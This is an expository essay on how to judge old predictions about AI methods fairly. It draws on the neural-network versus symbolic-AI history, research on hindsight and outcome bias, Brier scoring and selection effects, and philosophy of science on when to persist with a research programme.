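# How to judge whether past predictions about AI methods were fair

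## The disputed predictions and the three questions asked of them

Since the first AI programs of the 1950s, researchers and their critics have predicted which ways of building an intelligent machine would succeed and which would fail. Some of the harshest predictions have been about neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. By about 1970, much of the AI field had dismissed them. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, writes that the argument was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the 1980s. Today the leading AI systems are neural networks. For example, Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* describes one member of that 2026 family as a single transformer, a modern kind of neural network, that takes in images and sound as well as text.

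Many readers now think that the people who dismissed neural networks judged badly. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology guessed that neural networks with more layers would prove "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, called this guess "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". Whether Minsky and Papert judged badly depends not only on the later success of neural networks but also on what exactly they claimed, what they could have known in 1969, and whether they judged the approach they preferred as harshly.

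### Neural networks and symbolic AI

The basic part of a neural network is a unit that adds up evidence. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ, the unit outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, illustrate this with a seesaw that has seven evenly spaced places for pebbles. Number the places 1 to 7 from the left, with the pivot under place 4, and give each place a weight equal to its number minus 4, so that the weights run from −3 to 3. An input is 1 if there is a pebble at that place and 0 if there is none, and the threshold is 0. With pebbles at places 2, 5 and 7 the sum is −2 + 1 + 3 = 2, which is above the threshold, and the unit correctly reports that the seesaw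 tips to the right. Move the pebble at place 7 to place 1 and the sum becomes −3 − 2 + 1 = −4, so the unit outputs 0.

In this example a person chose the weights, but neural networks are attractive because a machine can find them itself. The trainer collects a sample of inputs with the right answers, and a procedure changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. If a unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the procedure raises the weights on the inputs that were active, and it lowers them in the opposite case.

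Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, built the perceptron of the late 1950s on this principle. A perceptron has two stages. The first is a set of fixed detectors, usually randomly wired, that each respond to some part of an image. The second is a seesaw unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. Training changes only the weights of this second stage.

Training a multilayer network also changes the intermediate weights. Intermediate units are useful for tasks such as detecting whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ. No single unit that receives only the two inputs can answer correctly in all four cases, whatever its weights, but three units together can. Unit A outputs 1 when the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. Unit B outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 1.5, which means both are 1. The final unit subtracts B's output from A's and outputs 1 if the result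 exceeds 0.5, which happens only when the inputs differ.

Those weights are easy to write down by hand but harder for a machine to learn, because the error shows up at the final unit and it isn't obvious which of the earlier weights caused it. Backpropagation solves this problem using units whose output varies smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1. It works back through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. Then it adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Olazaran recounts that several researchers had the idea early and met resistance within AI. The method won wide acceptance only in 1986, with the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

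The rival approach, symbolic AI, dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. Programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols, with rules for manipulating them, instead of training a system. An early example was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs in elementary logic. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon later asserted that a system of this type has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The word "necessary" makes this a prediction about rival approaches too, because it implies that any system that reached general intelligence would turn out to be a symbol system underneath.

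### Five sets of predictions

People arguing over who correctly predicted the future of AI return to the same few texts. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, traced many early forecasts to their original sources and quoted the oldest of the disputed texts in context.

- 1957–1967: Simon and Minsky, two founders of symbolic AI, made forecasts that readers usually take to mean human-level AI (a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can) within a few decades.
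- 1965: The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that AI was stagnating after early successes and that its methods rested on a mistaken picture of human thought.
- 1969: Minsky and Papert proved limits on what certain perceptrons can compute, and added their guess about networks with more layers.
- 1973: The British mathematician James Lighthill questioned the large claims of AI researchers in a review that helped persuade his government to cut its support.
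- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, mocked the enthusiasm for neural networks as a revolutionary road to AI, and readers still dispute whether he was predicting that they would fail.

Minsky appears twice, as an optimist about thinking machines and as a pessimist about a particular way of building them. These views are compatible, but they mean that nobody can sort these people into believers in AI and doubters.

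### Accuracy, reasonableness and even-handedness

Three questions apply to each of these predictions: did it come true (accuracy), did the evidence available at the time support it (reasonableness), and did the forecaster judge rival approaches by the same test (even-handedness)?

The three questions can have different answers for the same prediction. In an invented example, a reviewer in 1980 assesses two translation programs. Program A learns from examples, and program B follows hand-written rules. Over the previous five years, each has cut its error rate on test sentences from 60% to 55%. The reviewer predicts that B's method will translate a newspaper page acceptably by 1990 and that A's will not. In 1988 someone finds a much better way of training A, and a year later it translates whole pages. The prediction about A was inaccurate but reasonable, because an improvement of one point a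 year would have left A with 45% errors in 1990, and nobody in 1980 had any sign that the discovery was coming. However, the reviewer was not even-handed, because they held identical figures against A but not against B. Without the discovery, the prediction about A would have been accurate, and the other two answers would have been the same.

Accuracy is often harder to judge than it looks, because people disagree about what would count as success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. A careless reader could treat these as one forecast, even though the dates are 69 years apart.

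Reasonableness is harder still to judge, because a reader who knows the outcome has to imagine not knowing it. Psychologists call the usual failure hindsight bias. Muehlhauser tried the exercise and guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of study in the 1960s, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their hopes, and that with more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with the sceptics. He also found Dreyfus's report impressive, but conceded that he could never know how it would read to someone who didn't know what happened in the next fifty years. That seems right, and the same limit applies to anyone who now finds an old argument obviously good or bad.

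People at the time also could not wait for the outcome before judging. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, pointed out that the founders of a new technology need some way to judge its first steps before they can point to final success. A short hop on a beach did not prove that aeroplanes would carry passengers, yet the critics who dwelt on that now look foolish. His AI example was a small neural network, built by the researchers who revived the field, which learned to tell whether two inputs differ after 2,232 rounds of training. Papert thought it more useful to ask which tasks such a machine learns easily, which it learns badly, and why, than to ask whether its success was more impressive than its slowness.

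An even-handed judge would find similar faults in both camps. Minsky and Papert reported that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly as the tasks got harder, which was a fair reason for doubt. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, reached much the same verdict on the AI experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s in general, finding their techniques of little use outside "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". Anyone who dropped neural networks because they failed to scale up therefore had a similar reason to worry about symbolic AI. Both camps also made extravagant promises. In 1957, Rosenblatt expected devices like the perceptron eventually to translate languages and form concepts, and Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years.

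Applying the same test to both sides can still favor one of them. Symbolic programs had proved theorems, and by 1986 one called R1, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. A judge in 1970 could fairly have preferred symbolic AI if the preference rested on results of this kind and not on a standard that only neural networks had to meet.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

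Much of the disagreement about old predictions comes from confusing four claims, each of which depends on different facts: that a method cannot work in principle, that its present version cannot work, that it will not work within a stated time, and that it does not deserve funding now.

The claim that something cannot work in principle is the boldest, and a single working machine refutes it, no matter when it is built. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube made this kind of claim about machine intelligence as a whole, arguing from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems of mathematics cannot prove. Muehlhauser replies that the human brain is evidently intelligent without violating the theorem, so Taube needed to explain why a machine could not be. Dreyfus is harder to judge. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser thinks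 the rest of the report makes clear that he meant a computer running the symbolic programs of the day. Read without that context, his statements are about all computers for all time.

If someone claims only that the present version of a method cannot work, the success of a different version does not refute the claim. Papert defended *Perceptrons* on this ground. He wrote that readers took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this", namely serious limits on networks with one trained layer. His defence holds for the theorems but not for the guess about networks with more layers, which concerned the wider method. That guess was wrong, but Minsky and Papert had presented it as an intuition that further research ought to "elucidate (or reject)". The short quotation omits this hedge, which appears in the fuller passage reproduced on the quotation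 site Quotewise.

Claims about time need a date. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Without a deadline, Minsky could never lose the bet.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a much better prediction in 1963. He called neural networks an important line of research "with a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a genuine breakthrough in knowledge of the nervous system. He reasoned that the brain had about ten billion neurons, by the estimate of the day, while simulated networks had a few thousand at best, and that nobody would have known how to connect ten billion units anyway. His two decades ended in 1983, three years before backpropagation caught on.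 This was the most prominent doubt about neural networks that came with a deadline, and it was accurate and well argued. Someone who remembers only that Shannon was unimpressed by neural networks would mistakenly count him among the people who got it wrong.

Unlike the other claims, the claim that a method does not deserve funding now compares one use of money with others. A funder who turned down neural networks in 1970 because the computers were too small may have been right even though the method later succeeded. Papert admitted that he and Minsky wrote their book partly because they believed neural networks were wasting money and research effort. When funders follow such advice, they change the evidence by which people later judge the other claims. Research money for neural networks soon shrank to almost nothing, according to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. If that is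 right, Shannon's twenty quiet years were partly the result of other people's pessimism, and we can't tell from them how fast the method would have advanced with steady support.

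## Theoretical standards for judging a forecast after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more foreseeable than it was. Knowing the outcome can also make forecasters look wiser or more foolish than they were, which psychologists call outcome bias. Experimenters have measured both by giving people the same story with different endings.

### Experiments on hindsight and outcome bias

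Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper that made hindsight bias famous. Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four endings was. One group read only the account. Four other groups read an extra sentence saying that one of the endings had happened, with a different ending for each group, so three of these groups were told a false ending. Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students told that the Gurkas had won. In all 24 comparisons across several events, students rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an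 average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to one line of the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this line 5.78 if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had won, and 4.28 if they had no ending.

Fischhoff then gave 80 new students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without it. The instruction barely reduced the average shift, which was 9.2 points compared with 10.8 earlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, students guessed how other people who didn't know the ending had answered, and knowing the ending still shifted their guesses by 8.7 points.

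In Fischhoff's experiments, students who tried to ignore a known outcome were still influenced by it. Similarly, someone who tries to forget that neural networks succeeded will probably still find Rosenblatt's hopes more convincing, and Minsky and Papert's doubts less convincing, than a reader in 1969 did. Muehlhauser's estimate of what he would have believed in the 1960s is honest, but Fischhoff's students got this kind of estimate wrong. It is safer to use opinions recorded before the outcome was known, such as those of reviewers at the time.

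The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One succeeded, finding a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, and two failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations. None of the participants in these experiments had a stake in the events they judged. People who argue about neural networks often have one, which may well make the bias worse, but the experiments didn't test that.

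The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found a larger gap, with average ratings of 1.81 when the man lived and 0.45 when he died.

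Baron and Hershey's experiment on gambles is relevant to judging funders who passed over neural networks. Forty students judged a man who had to choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, they rated his thinking 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. People apparently judge a cautious choice more harshly because the rejected option would have succeeded, even when they know the odds.

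Bad luck can even outweigh better reasoning when people judge a decision-maker. In another experiment, students read about a classmate who drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Each red card won $20 and each black card won nothing. Switching makes more sense after drawing a black card, because it suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones. Yet when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

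Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot find out what the decision-maker knew. For example, if a funder in 1970 left no record of why they refused a grant for neural networks, the method's later success is a weak sign that they missed something. Shannon gave his reasons for doubting that neural networks would soon produce spectacular results, so the outcome adds much less evidence about the quality of his thinking.

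### Scores, and how selection spoils them

Weather forecasters have long needed a way to grade probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted one that would give them no incentive to "hedge" or play the system. For a single event, the Brier score is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error on the event not happening, which doubles the score.) A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gives it 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the event does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.09.

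The squaring is what removes the incentive to exaggerate. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster who states f can expect an average score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they actually believe.

Brier also compared forecasters with someone who knew only how often it rained. In an example with ten forecasts and three rainy periods, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while someone who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Pessimists about research methods should be compared with a similar baseline, because if most new methods fail, someone who dismisses them all will usually be right without knowing anything about them.

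Judging two forecasters by a single famous case can reverse their ranking. Suppose that ten unproven methods in ten unrelated fields each have a 10% chance of success, and that a forecaster correctly gives each of them 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If exactly one does, the forecaster's average squared error over all ten is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, while a rival who gave each method 30% has an average of (0.49 + 9 × 0.09)/10 = 0.13. But if people quote only the method that succeeded, the errors are 0.81 and 0.49, and the rival looks like the better forecaster.

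In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2, and compared a forecaster who made perfect use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's numbers. Over all the outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, it was 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

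Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses grocery sales to explain why selecting forecasts by their outcome is misleading. Any item that might sell has an expected number of sales above zero, so every item that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast. If a manager looks only at the unsold items, even a perfect forecaster seems too optimistic. Tichy's solution is to group forecasts by what was predicted instead of by what happened, for example by taking everything that was given a 10% chance and checking whether about a tenth of it occurred. Researchers still make this mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (October 2026) cites two recent studies that evaluated weather forecasts only on the occasions when extreme weather occurred.

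The same filter makes people who predicted a great success look like better judges than they are. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event is more likely to be a person who "raves about any new idea" than a careful judge of evidence. They studied professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had a spectacular success against the consensus were the worst forecasters in the long run. This is a good reason not to conclude from one success that an early enthusiast for neural networks had good judgment. It is a weaker reason to ignore an enthusiast who gave a specific argument, because a reader can check the argument.

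The disputed predictions about AI were also selected with the outcome known. People quote Minsky and Papert's guess that networks with more layers would prove "sterile" because such networks later succeeded, while hardly anyone collects correct dismissals of methods that went nowhere. The guess was wrong, but alone it is weak evidence of how good Minsky and Papert were at judging methods. They also gave no probability. A reader who now translates "sterile" into a 1% or 20% chance of success does so knowing the outcome, so for most old texts the Brier score is useful only as a model of fair grading.

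### Working out what a prediction claimed

Before grading an old prediction, a judge has to establish what it was. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a set of tools for this. They count any statement about future AI that could turn out to be false as a prediction, and they begin by sorting predictions into four types:

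- Timelines and outcomes give an event and usually a date, like Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years.
- Scenarios are conditional forecasts: if certain conditions hold, a certain result will follow.
- Plans promise that people who carry out a particular project will reach its goal.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about the obstacles facing an approach, or about the whole field. Minsky and Papert's guess belongs here.

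The type of forecast affects what counts as failure. A timeline fails if its date passes without the predicted event happening, but a scenario is not wrong if its condition was never met, and a plan is not wrong if nobody funded it.

The next step is to extract a claim that evidence could refute. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that AI was impossible, because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is hard to test, since the argument implies no limit on what a machine can do, so they extract a weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They also warn against the debater's trick of stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. Critics of Dreyfus are tempted to stretch his claims, and admirers of Minsky and Papert are tempted to narrow the pair's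 claims.

Armstrong and colleagues also advise judges to use the wording of the time and to ignore the forecaster's later explanations. Fischhoff's work supports this. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, he and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Later, the same people remembered their estimates as higher than they were for events they thought had happened.

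The judge then looks for hidden assumptions. Lucas's argument works only if a real program resembles an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of its beliefs at once. If a program is more like a person, who makes mistakes, Gödel's theorem is much less of a problem. Armstrong and colleagues allow the judge to supply assumptions that the forecaster never consciously made. That seems useful but risky, because the judge can easily pick out the one assumption that later failed and call it the obvious flaw, so a fair list would also include the assumptions that held.

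Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual resiliency check for forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining it. The judge asks whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. For example, the economist Robin Hanson used the dates of past upheavals such as farming and industry to estimate when the next one would come. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the industrial revolution could have come much later if Europe had lacked coal, so the dates look too accidental to support a forecast. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better on this check because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it.

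The same check can be applied to the belief that neural networks were bound to win, by asking whether they would have succeeded by now if video games had never created a mass market for the graphics chips that people later used to train them. The check is limited because it relies on the judge's sense of what could easily have gone differently, and hindsight bias weakens that sense.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from applying more work and resources, and people can often predict it well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives a good example. In 1995 a leading AI textbook plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows when one will arrive. Many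 doubts about neural networks were mainly doubts about insight. Shannon, for instance, made an exception for a genuine breakthrough.

An insight can be close even when nobody can forecast its date. Armstrong and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of an insight whose date nobody could forecast. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

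They also suggest a test of even-handedness, in which the judge imagines that someone quite different, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, made the prediction. This is meant to keep the forecaster's reputation from influencing the verdict. For predictions about AI methods, it makes sense to swap the method too. If a sentence about neural networks sounds foolish, but the same sentence about symbolic AI would have sounded prudent in 1970, the judge is probably reacting to the outcome.

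Armstrong and colleagues applied their tools to five cases. They found that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, was reasonable but wrong. They judged Dreyfus's critique largely right, though hard to believe when he made it in 1965. They also found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted fairly well but was bad at judging his own accuracy.

### How long to back an approach that hasn't worked

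None of this settles whether a researcher in 1970 was right to persist with neural networks or to abandon them. Philosophers of science argued about the general problem in the 1970s, mostly with examples from physics and chemistry.

Imre Lakatos, in a 1970 essay on the methodology of scientific research programmes, argued that people should judge a series of theories rather than each theory alone. A research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressing if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures away after the fact.

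Newton's theory of gravity provides an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also supposed that another planet, Vulcan, explained why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but nobody ever found it.

A method of building machines isn't quite a theory, so Lakatos's standard has to be adapted. We can reasonably ask whether each change to the method lets it do new things that its designers had not specifically built in. Neural network researchers would fail this test if they responded to every disappointment by asking for a larger machine, and the larger machine did no better. Symbolic AI researchers would fail it if they always responded by writing another rule for the case that had just gone wrong.

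Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard has no force without a time limit. A programme that is degenerating today may recover, so calling it degenerating does not show that researchers should abandon it. Any time limit would be arbitrary, because if researchers may wait ten years for a recovery, it is hard to see why they may not wait eleven. Lakatos himself discussed a programme that needed about a century to recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight of about 35.5 seemed to contradict this until chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

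Lakatos replied in 1971 that he had never meant to set a time limit. He wrote that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, so long as one admits that its record is poor and the risk is great. But he added that journals may refuse to publish such work and foundations may refuse to pay for it. Feyerabend thought this showed that either the standard forbids nothing or the people with the money set the time limit after all.

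Feyerabend seems to be right that Lakatos offers little advice to someone deciding what to work on. But Lakatos's reply is quite useful for judging people afterwards, because a historian can check whether they were honest about a method's record. By this standard, a supporter of neural networks in 1970 could reasonably carry on if they admitted what the networks had failed to do. A critic could reasonably call the record poor, but would need a further argument to conclude that it would stay poor.

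Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos and Feyerabend tended to treat as one. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, and Laudan based this decision on how well the theory solves problems overall. To pursue a theory is to work on it, and he based this decision on how fast the theory has been improving. Suppose one approach has solved 100 problems, but only two in the past five years, while a younger rival has solved 12, ten of them in that time. It would make sense to rely on the older approach and work on the younger one. Someone in 1970 could likewise have believed symbolic AI was well ahead and still have wanted some people to work on neural networks.

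Laudan's rule works poorly for approaches that few people are working on, because a method that has lost its funding tends to make little progress and so appears to have deserved the loss. A judge should at least compare each side's progress with the resources it had. Even then, the rule can fail just before an important insight, when there may be no progress to measure. In 1990 Philip Kitcher suggested a solution, which was to consider the whole research community instead of the individual. If everyone works on the approach most likely to succeed, nobody will discover that a less likely one works, so a field may do better when some of its members pursue the less likely one. On this view, a critic who advised colleagues to prefer symbolic AI gave much more modest advice than one who wanted research on neural networks to stop.

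### Explaining the winners and the losers

People who judge old predictions usually also want to explain why others believed them. They can be unfair here too, by attributing the losing side's beliefs to motives and the winning side's to evidence. On a common account of neural networks, for example, researchers rejected them because of rivalry and competition for money, and came back to them because of the merits of backpropagation.

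David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, set out a symmetry principle in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). It requires the same types of cause to explain true beliefs and false ones. A historian who asks what Minsky and Papert stood to gain from pessimism should therefore also ask what the researchers of the 1980s stood to gain from optimism, and what evidence each group had.

Laudan replied in 1981 that this assumes too much. Some people reach a belief by weighing evidence and others by wishful thinking, and these may be different kinds of cause. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont later made a similar point with the example of a man who runs out of a lecture hall shouting that there are elephants inside. Any explanation of his belief should depend on whether there are elephants. Bloor responds that he never denied the influence of the physical world. He argued that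 the same world, and often the same experiments, leave some people convinced and others not, so the facts alone cannot explain the difference.

The critics are right that the principle goes too far if it forbids a historian to conclude that one side had better evidence. But it seems hard to fault as a rule about which questions to ask. A historian who looks for evidence and self-interest on both sides can still find that the sides differed greatly in both.

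### Tests for an old prediction

A judge who wants to be fair to an old prediction about AI methods can put it through these tests:

1. Find the full original wording, and note which method, task, date and conditions it covers.
2. State what result would have shown it to be wrong, without stretching or shrinking the claim.
3. Compare the argument with the evidence of its day, and look for readers who judged it before the outcome.
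4. List the assumptions behind it, including those that held, and ask whether the outcome depended on grind or on an insight that nobody could have dated.
5. Look for the same person's other predictions, especially the ones that nobody quotes.
6. Swap the names of the rival methods and see whether the verdict changes.
7. Separate the belief that a method was behind from the advice to stop working on it.
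8. Ask about evidence and self-interest on both sides.

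## What early forecasts meant by general intelligence

The founders of AI forecast machines with general intelligence, but they had no shared definition of it. Some thought a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, so anyone who could program a machine to play great chess or prove mathematical theorems would have found most of them. In 1960, Herbert Simon wrote about machines able to do any work a person can do. The mathematician I. J. Good had in mind a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. A machine can meet one of these descriptions but not another, so a fair judge has to work out which one the forecaster was using.

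### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They treated intelligence as a collection of abilities that someone could describe and program.

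They expected much less from the summer itself. They thought ten well-chosen people working together for two months could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems. They also had not yet settled on symbolic AI. Neural networks were one of their seven topics, and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in them.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that "rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong". They found the plan plausible because its proposers had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people, and nobody had strong reason to think understanding English would be much harder. But they judged the predictions wrong because all the tasks proved far harder than the proposers had suggested and were still unfinished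 in 2014.

The first half of that verdict is better supported than the second. Armstrong and colleagues class the proposal as a plan, and a plan fails only if people carry it out and miss the goal. This one was barely carried out. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 requested, and only in December, when most of the people invited had already made plans for the summer. Some never came and most stayed briefly, so there was "no real joint work". Only two projects, Arthur Samuel's checkers-learning program and the Logic Theorist, had results from running programs. Those present considered the Logic Theorist a remarkable achievement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy traced a geometry-proving program and, in part, the programming language Lisp to the meeting, but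 called its direct scientific result "meager". He was writing from memory without checking documents, but if he was right, nobody tested whether ten people working together for a summer could make a significant advance.

The conjecture had no deadline, and machines now use language and solve many problems once reserved for humans. Researchers achieved this by training neural networks on enormous numbers of examples, not by describing the use of language precisely and then programming the description. They still can't fully explain how the trained networks work. The list of trained weights could count as a precise description, but that reading makes the conjecture weaker than it seemed in 1955, when readers would have expected a description that a person could write and understand.

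The proposal said that the major obstacle was the proposers' inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines, rather than a lack of machine capacity. That claim now looks wrong. The IBM 701, which one of the proposers had helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who thought such a machine might be enough was assuming that the human brain wastes most of its processing. In 1955 that assumption was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

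### Simon in 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to practical decisions. He and Newell published it as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The speech made four forecasts for the next ten years. The famous one was that a computer would become chess champion. The others were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

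The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) show how Simon and Newell reached these forecasts. They called a problem well-structured if someone could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with a known and practical procedure. A problem could be ill-structured if it was about words instead of numbers, had a vague goal, or had no practical procedure for solving it. An executive drafting a sick leave policy faces such a problem. They believed computers could now tackle ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the search for a solution. They concluded that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive" with the range that human minds had tackled.

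They therefore treated general intelligence as a general method of solving problems, and their evidence was a handful of programs that seemed to use it. Besides the Logic Theorist, they mentioned programs that had learned to tell the letter A from O, and others that designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed music. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

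A careful listener in 1957 could also have noticed that music was the only clear example of a problem with a vague goal. For music, Simon relied on the opinion of one "competent judge". Finding a proof is ill-structured in two ways, because it involves symbols and has no practical procedure, but its goal isn't vague, since a proof is either valid or not. Checkers also has a clear goal, because a game is won, lost or drawn. By contrast, people disagree about what would count as a good sick-leave policy.

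Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and from mathematicians, including Richard Bellman. One chess player, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, recalled laughing when he read about the chess program behind the forecast, because he "knew too much about chess". He misdates the speech to 1956, so his memory of what he thought at the time may be unreliable.

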